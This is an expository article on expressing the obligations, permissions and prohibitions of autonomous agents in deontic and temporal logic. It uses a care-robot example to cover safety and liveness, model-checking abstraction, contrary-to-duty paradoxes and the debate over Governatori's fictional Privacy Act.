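# Expressing the obligations, permissions and prohibitions of autonomous agents in deontic and temporal logic

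## The basic ideas behind norms, runs and abstraction

Autonomous agents, such as care robots and self-driving cars, are machines and programs that choose their actions without a person directing each step. Because they act among people, norms apply to them. A norm is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission, usually with a condition attached. For example, a car must stop if the light is red, a care robot must not share a patient's records, and a car may park in a certain place after six.

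Norms can be written in deontic logic or temporal logic. Deontic logic, mostly the work of philosophers, has operators for what ought to be and what may be. Temporal logic has operators for what is always, eventually or next the case, and computer scientists have used it since the late 1970s to specify and check programs. Its powerful checking software is a good reason to try writing norms in it, but the temporal formula may miss part of what a norm requires. The software also usually checks a simplified model of the agent, so a proof about the model might not hold for the agent itself.

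### A care robot and its four norms

Suppose a robot looks after a patient in a care home. Four norms apply to it:

- The bathroom ban: the robot must never enter the bathroom while someone is inside.
- The medicine duty: when a dose falls due, the robot must remind the patient within ten minutes.
- The fall permission: the robot may enter an occupied bathroom if it has detected a fall.
- The repair duty: if the robot has entered wrongly, it must leave at once and tell a nurse.

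The ban and the fall permission clash if read literally, so any sensible reader takes the permission as an exception to the ban. An explicit permission that works this way is called a strong permission. The repair duty comes into force only once the robot has broken the ban. Logicians call such a duty a contrary-to-duty obligation, and these obligations have been difficult to handle in deontic logic.

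The robot can violate the ban, so "the robot must not enter, and it has entered" is not a contradiction. If the door were locked and the robot had no means of opening it, "the robot is in the bathroom" would contradict the description of the system. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014), a critique of temporal logic as a language for norms, starts from the observation that agents can violate norms "without breaking the systems in which they appear".

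A designer can sometimes make a norm impossible to violate. Researchers on multi-agent systems (systems in which several agents share an environment) call this regimentation. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes it as making some of the system's possible paths inaccessible, which reduces the agents' autonomy. The alternative is to leave the paths open and attach consequences to those that violate the norm, which *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) calls regulated enforcement.

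*Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, raises two objections to regimentation, which means making violations impossible. Regimentation assumes that somebody can build the barrier, and it leaves no room for justified exceptions, such as a driver who speeds in an emergency. The second objection applies to the care robot, because a robot that physically cannot enter an occupied bathroom cannot help a patient who has fallen in there. Regimentation would also leave the repair duty with nothing to apply to. A model for studying norms therefore has to include violations, because in a model without wrongful entries, every formula about what the robot does after a wrongful entry is vacuously true.

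### Runs and the formulas that describe them

The standard model of a system that changes over time is a transition system. *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994) defines it as a set *S* of states, a set *I* of initial states, and a relation *R* containing the pairs (*s*, *s′*) for which the system can step from *s* to *s′*. For the care robot, a state specifies where the robot is, whether anyone is in the bathroom, and whether a dose is due at a given moment. Each step takes one minute.

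A run is an infinite sequence of states *s*₀*s*₁*s*₂… that begins in an initial state and follows *R* at every step. Real robots get switched off, so some executions stop. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, represent these executions by repeating the last state forever, which keeps every run infinite and avoids many special cases. A property is a set of runs, and a system has the property if all of its runs belong to the set.

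Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs. Its formulas start from atomic statements about a state, such as *occupied* or *nurse* (the robot is telling a nurse), and combine them with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" and with operators for time:

- X *p*, "next *p*": *p* holds in the next state.
- F *p*, "eventually *p*": *p* holds now or in some later state.
- G *p*, "always *p*": *p* holds now and in every later state.
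- *p* U *q*, "*p* until *q*": *q* holds now or later, and *p* holds in every state before then.

The operators can be nested. GF *p* means that *p* holds infinitely often, and FG *p* means that from some point on *p* always holds. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) also uses past versions of the operators, which suit conditions like "the robot has entered wrongly". If *wrong* stands for "the robot has just entered an occupied bathroom without having detected a fall", the ban with its exception becomes G ¬*wrong*.

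An LTL formula is true or false of one run. Describing the many runs that may branch off from a state requires the quantifiers A, "on all runs from here", and E, "on some run from here". Ben-Ari, Manna and Pnueli introduced paired operators of this kind in *The Temporal Logic of Branching Time*, and the logic CTL\*, which Clarke and colleagues use, allows a quantifier in front of any path formula. AG ¬*wrong* means that the robot keeps to the ban whatever happens, while EF *nurse* means only that it might at some point tell a nurse. When engineers say that a system satisfies an LTL formula, they mean that all its runs do, so the A is implicit. LTL has no counterpart of E. AG EF *out*, "at every moment the robot could still get out of the bathroom", concerns what the robot could do as well as what it does, and no LTL formula expresses it.

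### Safety and liveness

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the properties of programs in which several processes run at once into two kinds, because proving them requires two quite different techniques. A safety property states that something will not happen, for example that a process never puts a message into a full buffer. A liveness property states that something must happen, for example that the program terminates. The two are now usually summarised as "nothing bad ever happens" and "something good eventually happens".

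Alpern and Schneider made this exact. Their idea was that the bad thing in a safety property has to be irremediable. Once it has happened, no continuation of the run can put matters right. Write σᵢ for the first *i* states of a run σ, and αβ for the finite sequence α followed by the infinite sequence β. Then:

- *P* is a safety property if, for every σ outside *P*, there is an *i* such that σᵢβ is outside *P* for every β.
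- *P* is a liveness property if, for every finite α, there is a β such that αβ is in *P*.

These definitions are still in use. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) restates that a finite initial part of a run can definitely refute a safety property, and that every finite sequence can be extended to a run that satisfies a given liveness property.

The bathroom ban is a safety property because a run violates it as soon as the robot wrongly enters, and nothing the robot does afterwards can undo the violation. The second half of the repair duty, G(*wrong* → F *nurse*), is a liveness property. It requires that the robot eventually tell a nurse after every wrongful entry, and however long the robot has kept quiet, it can still tell one in the next minute.

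The deadline makes the medicine duty a safety property, even though the duty requires something to happen and so sounds like liveness. Once ten minutes have passed without a reminder, no later reminder can satisfy it. Without the deadline, it would be a liveness property.

This matters to whoever supervises the robot. A nurse watching it can catch a breach of the ban or of the medicine duty when it occurs. She can never catch a breach of the undated duty to report, because the robot might always be about to do it. One might conclude that undated duties are worthless, and Lamport (2025), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, half agrees. Nobody lives for ever, so in theory liveness is useless. In practice he finds it useful, since a program that never terminates certainly won't terminate soon enough, and since a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties. A robot that sits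 on its charger all day has a spotless record on the bathroom ban. (It does break the medicine duty, so a deadline can do some of the work for which Lamport wants liveness.)

Many norms combine a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "Leave at once and tell a nurse" requires being out of the bathroom one step after a wrongful entry, which is a safety property, and eventually telling a nurse, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property *P*, let *P̄* contain every run whose finite initial parts can all be continued to some run in *P*. This is the smallest safety property that includes *P*. Let *L* contain the runs in *P* and those outside *P̄*. The runs in both *P̄* and *L* are exactly those in *P*. *L* is a liveness property because every finite α has a continuation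 in *L*. If some continuation of α is in *P*, it is in *L*. If none is, every continuation of α lies outside *P̄* and so is in *L*.

Manna and Pnueli proposed a finer classification. Alongside safety, it includes guarantee properties, F *p*, which a finite part of a run can establish for certain; recurrence properties, GF *p*; and persistence properties, FG *p*. (In all of these *p* may refer to the past.) Combining safety and guarantee properties with "and", "or" and "not" yields what they call obligation properties, because a typical member, "if *p* ever happens, then *q* happens at some point", resembles a conditional promise. The class is unrelated to duties. It contains every safety property, including "the corridor light is always on", which isn't anyone's duty. It excludes the duty to tell a nurse after each wrongful entry, because "every *p* is eventually followed by *q*" is a recurrence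 property. Spot, a software library for temporal logic, still sorts formulas into these classes, and its label "obligation" does not show that a formula expresses a duty.

### Why a proof about a simplified model can hold for the real system

A model checker is a program that decides whether a transition system satisfies a temporal formula. The main difficulty is the size of the system, because each added variable multiplies the number of states. Clarke, Grumberg and Long were able to check a circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states only by replacing it with a smaller model.

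Their method uses a function *h* that sends each state of the real, or concrete, system to a state of the abstract one. Typically *h* merges many concrete states into one abstract state. Three conditions make the result an over-approximating abstraction:

1. If *s* is an initial state, so is *h*(*s*).
2. If the concrete system can step from *s* to *s′*, the abstract system can step from *h*(*s*) to *h*(*s′*).
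3. The atomic statements in the formula under test have the same truth value in *s* and in *h*(*s*).

The abstract system may have further initial states and further steps. It must not lack any that the conditions require.

More generally, one can replace the function by a relation between concrete and abstract states. The relation is a simulation, and the abstract system simulates the concrete one, if related states agree on the atomic statements, every concrete initial state has a related abstract initial state, and the abstract system can match each concrete step from a related state with a step that leads to a related state. Dams, Grumberg and Gerth report in *Generation of Reduced Models for Checking Fragments of CTL* that two models agree on every formula of CTL\* that quantifies only over all runs exactly when each simulates the other.

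Let *P* be any property of runs that depends only on those atomic statements, and suppose that every abstract run has it. Take any concrete run *s*₀*s*₁*s*₂… and apply *h* to each state. The sequence *h*(*s*₀)*h*(*s*₁)*h*(*s*₂)… begins in an abstract initial state by condition 1, and each of its steps is an abstract step by condition 2, so it is an abstract run and has *P*. Condition 3 ensures that the same atomic statements are true at the same positions in both runs, so the concrete run also has *P*.

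This proof maps each infinite concrete run as a whole to an abstract run, without relying on finite initial parts, so it works for liveness as well as safety. It also preserves deadlines, because minute ten of the concrete run maps to minute ten of the abstract one. Clarke and colleagues proved a liveness property this way, showing that an array of hardware cells eventually sorts eight numbers. For each 16-bit number, their abstraction kept only whether it was smaller than some value *c*.

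### False alarms

The price is that the abstract system may have runs to which nothing in the concrete system corresponds. Five states are enough to show it. Suppose the robot has just entered the bathroom wrongly (W). It goes into the near end of the corridor (C₁), then to the far end (C₂), tells the nurse there (N), and returns to its charger (D), where it stays. The only concrete run is

W → C₁ → C₂ → N → D → D → …

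and on it the robot does its duty. Now merge C₁ and C₂ into a single abstract state C, which is reasonable enough, since neither *wrong* nor *nurse* is true in either of them. The step from C₁ to C₂ becomes a step from C to itself. The abstract system therefore has the run

W → C → C → C → …

on which the robot wanders the corridor for ever and no nurse hears of anything. A model checker will report that the robot can break its repair duty. The robot can't.

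In *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues call such a run a spurious counterexample. Their example is a traffic light whose green and yellow states are merged into "go", which gives the model a run that never returns to red. Such loops are the usual obstacle to proving liveness properties on an abstract model, but abstraction can also make safety properties fail. The concrete robot tells the nurse three minutes after entering and so meets a three-minute deadline, which the abstract run already breaks with its opening W, C, C, C.

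The remedy is to put back some of the detail. Their procedure finds the shortest opening of the false run that no concrete run matches, here W, C, C, C, and splits its last abstract state. Splitting C gives back C₁ and C₂, and the alarm disappears. This restores the whole original system because the example is so small, but larger systems can keep most of the simplification. On a Fujitsu chip design of about 10,000 lines, which two existing checkers had failed to verify, the program abstracted 144 variables, needed three rounds of refinement and found a subtle design error. Finding the coarsest split that works is computationally intractable in general (NP-hard), so the program uses a good split that may not be the coarsest.

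A false alarm only wastes time, but when a claim is about "some run", the extra runs can produce a false pass, which is worse. The abstract robot has the run W → C → N → D → …, on which it reaches the nurse two minutes after the wrongful entry. The claim "On some run the robot tells a nurse within two minutes" is therefore true of the model but false of the robot, which needs three. Clarke and colleagues pointed out in 1994 that their theorem does not cover such properties, and one of the three added in a footnote a preference for systems that will do something useful over systems that might. That preference is reasonable for circuits but harder to maintain for norms, because after the robot has entered the bathroom, one of the first questions will be whether it could have stayed out.

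## Deontic logic and the puzzle of duties that follow a violation

Modern deontic logic begins with a system that the philosopher von Wright published in 1951. Mally had proposed a system in 1926, but it implied that whatever ought to be the case is the case, which made it impossible to violate a rule.

### Standard deontic logic

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes standard deontic logic (SDL) as the benchmark system. SDL adds one operator, O, to ordinary propositional logic, and O*p* means "it ought to be that *p*". It defines prohibition and permission using O, so *p* is forbidden if its negation is obligatory, O¬*p*, and permissible, P*p*, if its negation is not obligatory, ¬O¬*p*. O and P are duals, like "all" and "some", so O*p* is equivalent to ¬P¬*p*.

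Beyond propositional logic, SDL has two axioms and a rule:

- K: O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If a conditional is obligatory and so is its "if" part, then so is its "then" part.
- D: O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. Nothing is obligatory together with its opposite.
- Necessitation: if *p* is a theorem, so is O*p*.

The last of these is odd, since nobody has a duty to make logical truths true, and logicians keep it mostly for convenience. Together with K, it yields the rule RM, under which O*p* → O*q* is a theorem whenever *p* → *q* is. Ross pointed out in 1941 that, under RM, a duty to post a letter entails a duty to post it or burn it.

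The semantics uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Each world has a set of acceptable, or "ideal", worlds, in which everyone meets all the obligations that hold in the original world. O*p* is true in a world if *p* is true in all of its acceptable worlds, and P*p* is true if *p* is true in at least one of them. Every world must have at least one acceptable world, which makes D valid. If O*p* and O¬*p* were both true, *p* and ¬*p* would both have to be true in that acceptable world.

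In SDL, a world need not be acceptable to itself. If *e* stands for "the robot enters the occupied bathroom", O¬*e* and *e* can therefore both be true, so SDL can describe a violation. However, it only sorts worlds into acceptable and unacceptable ones and cannot rank one unacceptable world above another. A duty that follows a violation needs such a ranking, because it requires the less bad of two unacceptable worlds.

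### Weak and strong permission

P*p* is a weak permission, because it is only the absence of a duty to the contrary. If the care home's rules do not mention humming in the corridor, the robot may hum. The fall permission is a strong permission, which exists only because somebody wrote it down.

SDL cannot express strong permissions. It defines the permission P*e* as the denial of the ban O¬*e*, so the two contradict each other. SDL also cannot represent a rulebook with gaps, because one of its theorems is that everything is obligatory, forbidden or optional (permissible both to do and to omit). Von Wright objected in 1968 that an authority may have issued no command, prohibition or permission about something.

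The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates a related distinction with the sentence "You may park here for one hour", which an official can use to grant a permission and a passer-by can use to report one. A weak permission doesn't have to be granted, because it exists whenever no rule forbids the action. A robot's designers have to decide whether it may do whatever the rules don't cover.

### Chisholm's four sentences

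In 1963 Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about these four sentences:

1. It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. Jones does not go.

The statements describe an ordinary situation. They seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. A good formalisation should preserve both features.

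Let *g* stand for "Jones goes" and *t* for "Jones tells them". The wording suggests O*g*, O(*g* → *t*), ¬*g* → O¬*t* and ¬*g*. By K, the second formula gives O*g* → O*t*, which with the first gives O*t*. The third and fourth give O¬*t*. By D, O*t* and O¬*t* cannot both be true, so the four formulas are jointly inconsistent.

The only other options in SDL are to move the O in the second or third sentence, and each of them makes a sentence redundant:

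| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(*g* → *t*) | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | Contradiction |
| O(*g* → *t*) | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | 3 follows from 1 |
| *g* → O*t* | ¬*g* → O¬*t* | 2 follows from 4 |
| *g* → O*t* | O(¬*g* → ¬*t*) | 3 follows from 1, and 2 from 4 |

In the second row, sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 because Jones goes in every acceptable world, so any conditional that begins "if Jones does not go" is vacuously true there. O(¬*g* → *t*), which prescribes the opposite, follows for the same reason. In the third row, *g* → O*t* is true merely because *g* is false.

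The robot's repair duty produces the same puzzle. The robot ought to stay out, and it ought to be that if it stays out, it doesn't call the nurse about a wrongful entry. If it enters, it ought to call her, and it does enter.

Giving up D removes the contradiction but leaves a worse problem, because Jones still has a duty to tell and a duty not to tell. SDL combines these into a duty to do both, and since everything follows from a contradiction, RM then makes everything obligatory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes another difficulty, called the pragmatic oddity. If you ought to keep a promise, and you ought to apologise because you are not keeping it, then you ought both to keep it and to apologise for not keeping it. Governatori and Rotolo's *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity* blocks this by combining duties only when each is independent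 of the violation of the others.

### Gentle murder

James Forrester's puzzle of 1984 needs only one rule, one fallback and one fact:

1. Doe ought not to kill his mother: O¬*k*.
2. If he does kill her, he ought to kill her gently: *k* → O*m*.
3. He kills her: *k*.

The second and third premises imply O*m*. Killing her gently is a way of killing her, so *m* → *k* is a logical truth. By RM, O*m* then implies O*k*, which means Doe ought to kill his mother. By D, O*k* contradicts the first premise.

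One can avoid the contradiction by rejecting RM, which Ross's letter already made suspect. But RM also licenses inferences that everyone wants to keep, such as the step from "the robot ought to tell a nurse within a minute" to "the robot ought to tell a nurse". The other option is to block the derivation of O*m*. If the O goes in front of the whole conditional, O(*k* → *m*), then O*m* doesn't follow, but the rule is redundant for the same reason as in Chisholm's case. "If Doe kills her, he does so brutally" would be equally obligatory. According to Robinson's *Reply to “Forrester's Paradox”* (online 2010), Forrester's own second rule had this wide form, and Forrester used an additional principle of "adverbial detachment" to reach the contradiction.

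For example, the care home might have a rule that the robot must not enter an occupied bathroom, but that if it does, it must enter with its camera off. Entering with the camera off logically implies entering.

### Conditional duties and a ranking of worlds

Nearly all deontic logicians now agree that no combination of a one-place O and the ordinary "if … then" can express sentences like Chisholm's third. One popular solution is to use a two-place, or dyadic, operator O(*q*/*p*), which means "it ought to be that *q*, given *p*". The plain O*q* then becomes O(*q*/⊤), where ⊤ is any logical truth.

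Hansson gave the operator a semantics in 1969 by ranking worlds from better to worse. O(*q*/*p*) is true if *q* is true in all the best worlds in which *p* is true. David Lewis's version, which Loewer and Belzer (1983), in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, use, requires that some world with both *p* and *q* rank above every world with *p* but not *q*. For the robot, suppose the ranking is:

1. It stays out and does not call the nurse.
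2. It stays out and calls her, which is a false alarm.
3. It enters and tells her.
4. It enters and does not tell her.

The best world overall is the first, so the robot ought to stay out. The best world in which it enters is the third, so given entry it ought to tell the nurse. Given that it stays out, it ought not to call her. All three statements remain true even if the robot enters. The duties are also independent, because swapping worlds 3 and 4 reverses only the repair duty, and swapping worlds 1 and 2 affects only the rule about false alarms. The camera rule also works as long as entering with the camera off ranks above entering with it on, even though both rank below staying out.

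The same operator can also accommodate the permission to enter after a fall. "Given that the bathroom is occupied, stay out" does not entail "given that it is occupied and the patient has fallen, stay out", because the robot may go in in the best worlds where the patient has fallen.

One minor cost is that O(*p*/*p*) is valid in Lewis's system, so that given a murder, there ought to be a murder. This is harmless as a remark about the best murder-worlds but strange as a duty. The bigger cost concerns when a conditional duty becomes an unconditional one, which logicians call detachment. There are two rules for it:

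- Factual detachment: from *p* and O(*q*/*p*), infer O*q*.
- Deontic detachment: from O*p* and O(*q*/*p*), infer O*q*.

Chisholm's sentences show that one cannot accept both factual and deontic detachment without restriction, because factual detachment gives Jones a duty not to tell and deontic detachment gives him a duty to tell. The ranking semantics validates only deontic detachment. Even if the robot enters the bathroom, and it is true that it ought to tell the nurse if it enters, it doesn't follow that the robot ought to tell the nurse. This makes the conditional duty of little use to whoever has to program the robot.

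The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* uses the gentle murder example to show an unpleasant consequence of accepting factual detachment instead. The fact that Doe will kill his mother is enough to oblige him to kill her gently, even though he could easily avoid killing her. A common compromise is to detach the duty only when *p* is settled, meaning that nobody can now change it.

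An agent's duties depend partly on what counts as settled. Carmo and Jones (2002) distinguish ideal from actual obligations, and make the actual ones depend partly on what the agent has decided to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes it too easy to escape a duty, since you could replace your duty to keep a promise with a duty to apologise just by deciding to break the promise. The objection seems right, and it is more pressing for robots, whose plans are explicit data. A robot whose planner has chosen a route through the occupied bathroom still has a duty to stay out, because it can choose another route.

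### Duties that change with time

Loewer and Belzer supply the missing step from conditional to actual duties by attaching a time to each actual duty. In their version of the story, Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother, and to call if she buys it. If she doesn't buy it, she ought not to call. She never buys the ticket. While she still can, she ought to buy it and call. Once it is too late, she ought not to call. These duties hold at different times, so they don't conflict.

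Their semantics ranks histories, which are possible courses of events over time. The histories open at time *t* are those that agree with the actual one up to *t*, and something ought to be the case at *t* exactly when it is true in all the best open histories. At the start, all four of the robot's histories are open, and in the best one it stays out and makes no call. Once it has entered, only the last two remain open, and in the better one it tells the nurse, so the repair duty has become an actual duty.

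Even a settled condition doesn't always justify detachment, because some other settled fact may change what ought to be done. Loewer and Belzer therefore also require the condition to be "ethically sufficient", meaning roughly that no further fact would change the duty. In the Riggs case, a valid will was a reason for a grandson to inherit, but the court refused him the money because he had murdered his grandfather. Similarly, "the bathroom is occupied" is not ethically sufficient for "stay out", since the patient may have fallen.

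Awkwardly, whatever is settled counts as obligatory, because it is true in every open history and therefore in the best ones. After the wrongful entry, it "ought" to be that the robot entered. Loewer and Belzer reply that their operator is meant for deliberation, when only open options matter. They define a second operator for passing judgement, which evaluates the duty as of some earlier moment. Anyone investigating the incident would need the second operator.

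Adding time to the logic does not solve the puzzle when the violation and the act required by the secondary duty happen together. Prakken and Sergot make this point about gentle murder, where there is no interval between killing and killing gently. Before the act, the best open histories contain no murder, so Doe has no actual duty to be gentle. Once he has acted, the manner of the killing is settled too, and on Loewer and Belzer's semantics whichever manner he chose counts as obligatory. He therefore never has an actual duty of gentleness that he could still meet or break. The conditional duty remains true throughout, so one can still say that a brutal murder is worse, but the duty never detaches in time to guide him. The robot's camera rule has the same problem if the robot enters and switches off the camera in a single step.

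Chisholm's own example is also hard to fit. Jones would probably phone his neighbours before setting out. At that point he can still go, and in the best open history he phones and then goes, so he ought to phone. If he then stays at home, the neighbours are left waiting for help. Once it is settled that he won't go, the duty not to phone comes too late to help, because he has already phoned.

Other cases have no order in time. Prakken and Sergot imagine regulations for a holiday cottage: there must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white. This example also counts against the suggestion that the puzzles come from confusing acts with circumstances, because both the violation and the fallback are states of affairs. In another version, there ought to be no dog. If there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign, but if there is a dog, there ought to be a sign. The Internet Encyclopedia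 of Philosophy shows that many systems with both time and dyadic obligation still derive a contradiction from these rules once there is a dog. Because there is a dog, the duty to have a sign detaches, but the duty to have no dog still yields a duty to have no sign.

### Anderson's violation marker

Alan Ross Anderson proposed in 1958 to do without a primitive O. (Stig Kanger had much the same idea independently.) Let *v* mean "a violation has occurred" and □ mean "necessarily". Then O*p* is defined as

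□(¬*p* → *v*),

"*p* is obligatory" can be defined as "necessarily, if not *p*, then a violation has occurred". Writing *v* for "a violation has occurred", the only special axiom needed is ¬□*v*, meaning that violations are avoidable. D, the principle that *p* and ¬*p* are never both obligatory, follows from this axiom. If both were obligatory, *v* would be true whether or not *p* was, so *v* would be necessary, which the axiom rules out. One can prove every other theorem of SDL in the same way.

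The reduction has problems as an account of what obligation is. If *v* means that somebody has broken an obligation, the definition is circular. Anderson originally read *v* as something like "there is a liability to sanction", which avoids the circle, but there seem to be duties that nobody has a right to punish you for neglecting. It is also unclear what kind of necessity connects a missed dose of medicine with a violation. If whatever is necessary in this sense is also true, the reduction makes O(O*p* → *p*), "it ought to be that obligations are fulfilled", provable, although it is not a theorem of SDL.

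The reduction has a more basic problem with duties that follow a violation. It contains SDL, so the puzzles of Chisholm and Forrester also arise in it. Its single violation marker is true in every world where the robot wrongly enters, so the marker cannot distinguish entering with the camera off from entering with the camera on.

Meyer's logic of actions (1988) counts an action as forbidden if performing it always leads to a state where the marker is true. In his system, a sequence that starts with a forbidden action is itself forbidden, so after a forbidden action every further action is forbidden. Once the robot has wrongly entered, telling the nurse and not telling her are both forbidden. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on a critique by Anglberger, shows that if we add the reasonable axiom that an action and its omission are never both obligatory, we can prove that no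 possible action is forbidden.

Separate markers for separate norms avoid much of this. Let *v*₁ record breaches of the ban and *v*₂ breaches of the camera rule, and let *c* stand for "the camera is off":

- □(*e* → *v*₁)
- □((*e* ∧ ¬*c*) → *v*₂)

Entering with the camera off triggers only *v*₁, while entering with it on triggers both markers. The two rules are consistent, and the second does not follow from the first, because they have different markers. Giving each marker a weight and adding up the weights of those triggered produces a ranking of the kind Hansson used.

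Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, take a similar approach using answer set programming, in which a solver finds the combinations of facts that satisfy a set of written rules. They encode norms as weak constraints, which a solution may break. The solver minimises the total weight of broken constraints, starting with the most important level. They encode the white fence as a secondary duty and warn against treating it as an exception, because "there may be a fence if it is white" would not convey that even a white fence is undesirable. They also used the method to filter out forbidden moves by an agent playing Pac-Man under added "ethical" rules.

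Markers appeal to engineers because they are ordinary atomic statements, which existing model checkers can handle without any deontic operator. An example is *wrong* in the care robot's formula G ¬*wrong*. Logicians of agency use the idea too. For instance, Bartha (1993) takes an agent to be obliged to see to something if it is settled that there will be wrongdoing unless she does.

The drawback is that the modeller must work out beforehand exactly when each marker is true, including all the exceptions. The finished model also loses the distinction between weak and strong permission, because the resulting state has no marker whether the rules expressly allow an action or never mention it.

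## Writing a norm as a temporal formula over an agent's runs

LTL would not need violation markers if its formulas could express norms directly, for instance with "always" standing for "obligatory". Since 2014, researchers have debated whether they can, mostly by discussing one invented statute.

### The Privacy Act

The statute comes from Guido Governatori's *Thou Shalt is not You Will*. It is fictional, though Governatori modelled it on Australia's privacy principles, and it has three sections:

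1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

Under the Act, personal and medical information do not overlap. Suppose a company without a court order collects some of each, then destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses the company for collecting the personal information but does not make the collection permitted. Because the company was never permitted to collect personal information, the ban on collecting medical information applied to it, and it broke that ban.

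Governatori translates a ban with G, because a ban has to hold throughout. Since permission is the dual of obligation and F is the dual of G, "permitted" becomes "eventually". The first attempt fails at once. It expresses "the ban has been violated" as G ¬*personal* ∧ *personal*, which is a contradiction because G covers the present moment. Governatori therefore defines a new operator for compensation. φ ⊗ ψ is true of a run if φ always holds, or if φ fails at some moment and ψ holds then or later. With the exceptions written into the conditions, the Act becomes:

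- N1: ¬*order* → (¬*personal* ⊗ *destroy*)
- N2: *order* → F *personal*
- N3: G ¬*personal* → G ¬*medical*
- N4: F *personal* → F *medical*

There is never a court order on the company's run. The company collects both kinds of information in one state and destroys the personal information in the next. N1 is true because the destruction follows the collection. N2 is true because there is no order, N3 because its "if" part is false, and N4 because both kinds of collection happen. The run therefore counts as compliant under the translation.

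Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including corporate counsel, high court judges and law professors. All agreed without hesitation that collecting the medical information was illegal. Governatori calls this a "pseudo empirical validation" because only a court or similar authority could settle the question, but a court seems unlikely to disagree.

The translation also rejects runs that it should accept. N3 and N4 together make "the company collects personal information at some point" equivalent to "the company collects medical information at some point". A company that has a court order and collects only personal information breaks N4, even though the Act allows this and a footnote in the paper calls the equivalence harmless. The Act also allows a company to have an order and never use it, but this breaks N2.

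### Three formulas for the same Act

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies with N1–N4 and not with LTL. "Permitted" and "will eventually happen" have completely different meanings, so a translation that equates them was bound to fail. They do not translate the Act section by section. Instead they write one formula for each kind of run:

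- Fully compliant: G(*order* ∨ (¬*personal* ∧ ¬*medical*))
- Weakly compliant: F(¬*order* ∧ *personal*) ∧ G((¬*order* ∧ *personal*) → F *destroy*) ∧ G(¬*order* → ¬*medical*)
- Violating: F(¬*order* ∧ (*medical* ∨ (*personal* ∧ ¬F *destroy*)))

Full compliance means that the company violates no norm. Weak compliance means that it violates at least one norm but fulfils the duty triggered by each violation, here by destroying the data. Every run satisfies exactly one of the three formulas. The troublesome run satisfies the third, because the company collects medical information without an order.

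Governatori anticipated this kind of reply in the 2014 paper. He conceded that one could list all the paths that breach no norm and work back from them to a specification, but called the exercise useless because humans would have to do the legal reasoning first, and a system would always satisfy a specification derived from its own paths.

The second reason does not affect the reply, because Alechina and colleagues derived their formulas from the Act, and a company's system can violate them. The first reason is a good one. Section 3 makes the medical ban depend on whether collecting personal information is *permitted*. The formulas use *order* because somebody worked out that a court order is the only source of permission. If parliament added the person's consent as a second exception to section 1, section 3 would not need redrafting, but an engineer would have to find and change every *order*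 in the formulas that stands for a permission.

*A Software Tool for Legal Drafting* (Gorín, Mera and Schapachnik, 2011) presents FormaLex, an earlier tool that uses model checkers to look for incoherence in regulations. FormaLex avoids the problem by excluding rules like section 3 of the Privacy Act, whose condition is itself the validity of another norm. Gorín and colleagues set such rules aside as having no equivalent in software specifications. The tool translates obligations with G, as Governatori does, but treats a permission as a test that the set of legal runs must pass. If the user flags the permission as an exception, the tool rewrites the ban, so that "killing is forbidden" becomes "killing is forbidden unless in self-defence". It does this automatically in simple cases but needs help in others.

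### An operator for "obligatory" and a formula for compliant runs

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish explicit from implicit representations of norms. An explicit representation would be an LTL operator that means "obligatory" and behaves as O does in deontic logic. An implicit representation is a compliance formula, true of exactly the runs on which the agent does not violate the norm.

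The compliance formula for "*p* is obligatory when *q*" is G(*q* → *p*). This formula does not mean that *p* is obligatory, because it is also true of a run in a world without rules where *p* happens to hold whenever *q* does.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that no explicit representation exists. Suppose that an LTL formula Ob(*p*, *q*) expresses "*p* is obligatory when *q*" and is true of exactly the runs that comply. The proof then goes as follows:

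1. Take an obligation that some run σ complies with. Ob(*p*, *q*) is true of σ.
2. The negation, ¬Ob(*p*, *q*), should express "*p* is not obligatory when *q*", which is a weak permission to omit *p*.
3. No run can violate a permission, so σ complies with this one too.
4. Therefore ¬Ob(*p*, *q*) is also true of σ, which is a contradiction.

The proof requires only one run that complies with the obligation and also, under a different rulebook, with the permission. A robot that never goes near the bathroom provides one, since it obeys the ban where there is one and does nothing wrong where entering is permitted. Step 3 asserts much more than this and may be too strong, because a care home that permits its robot to enter after a fall and then locks the door has arguably violated the permission. But rejecting the weaker claim would mean holding that whoever refrains from a permitted act violates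 the permission, which is absurd.

The proof depends more on step 4, which assumes that truth and compliance coincide for permissions as well as for obligations. For obligations alone, G(*q* → *p*) is sufficient. Its negation, F(*q* ∧ ¬*p*), describes the runs that contain a violation. The proof therefore relies on the fact that the opposite of complying is violating, while the opposite of having an obligation is not having one.

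The proof of that fact uses only negation and no temporal operators, so it applies to LTL and to any other logic that evaluates formulas on single runs and equates truth with compliance. It does not apply to standard deontic logic, where "the robot ought to stay out" can be true even while the robot is inside, violating the obligation.

### Duties with and without deadlines

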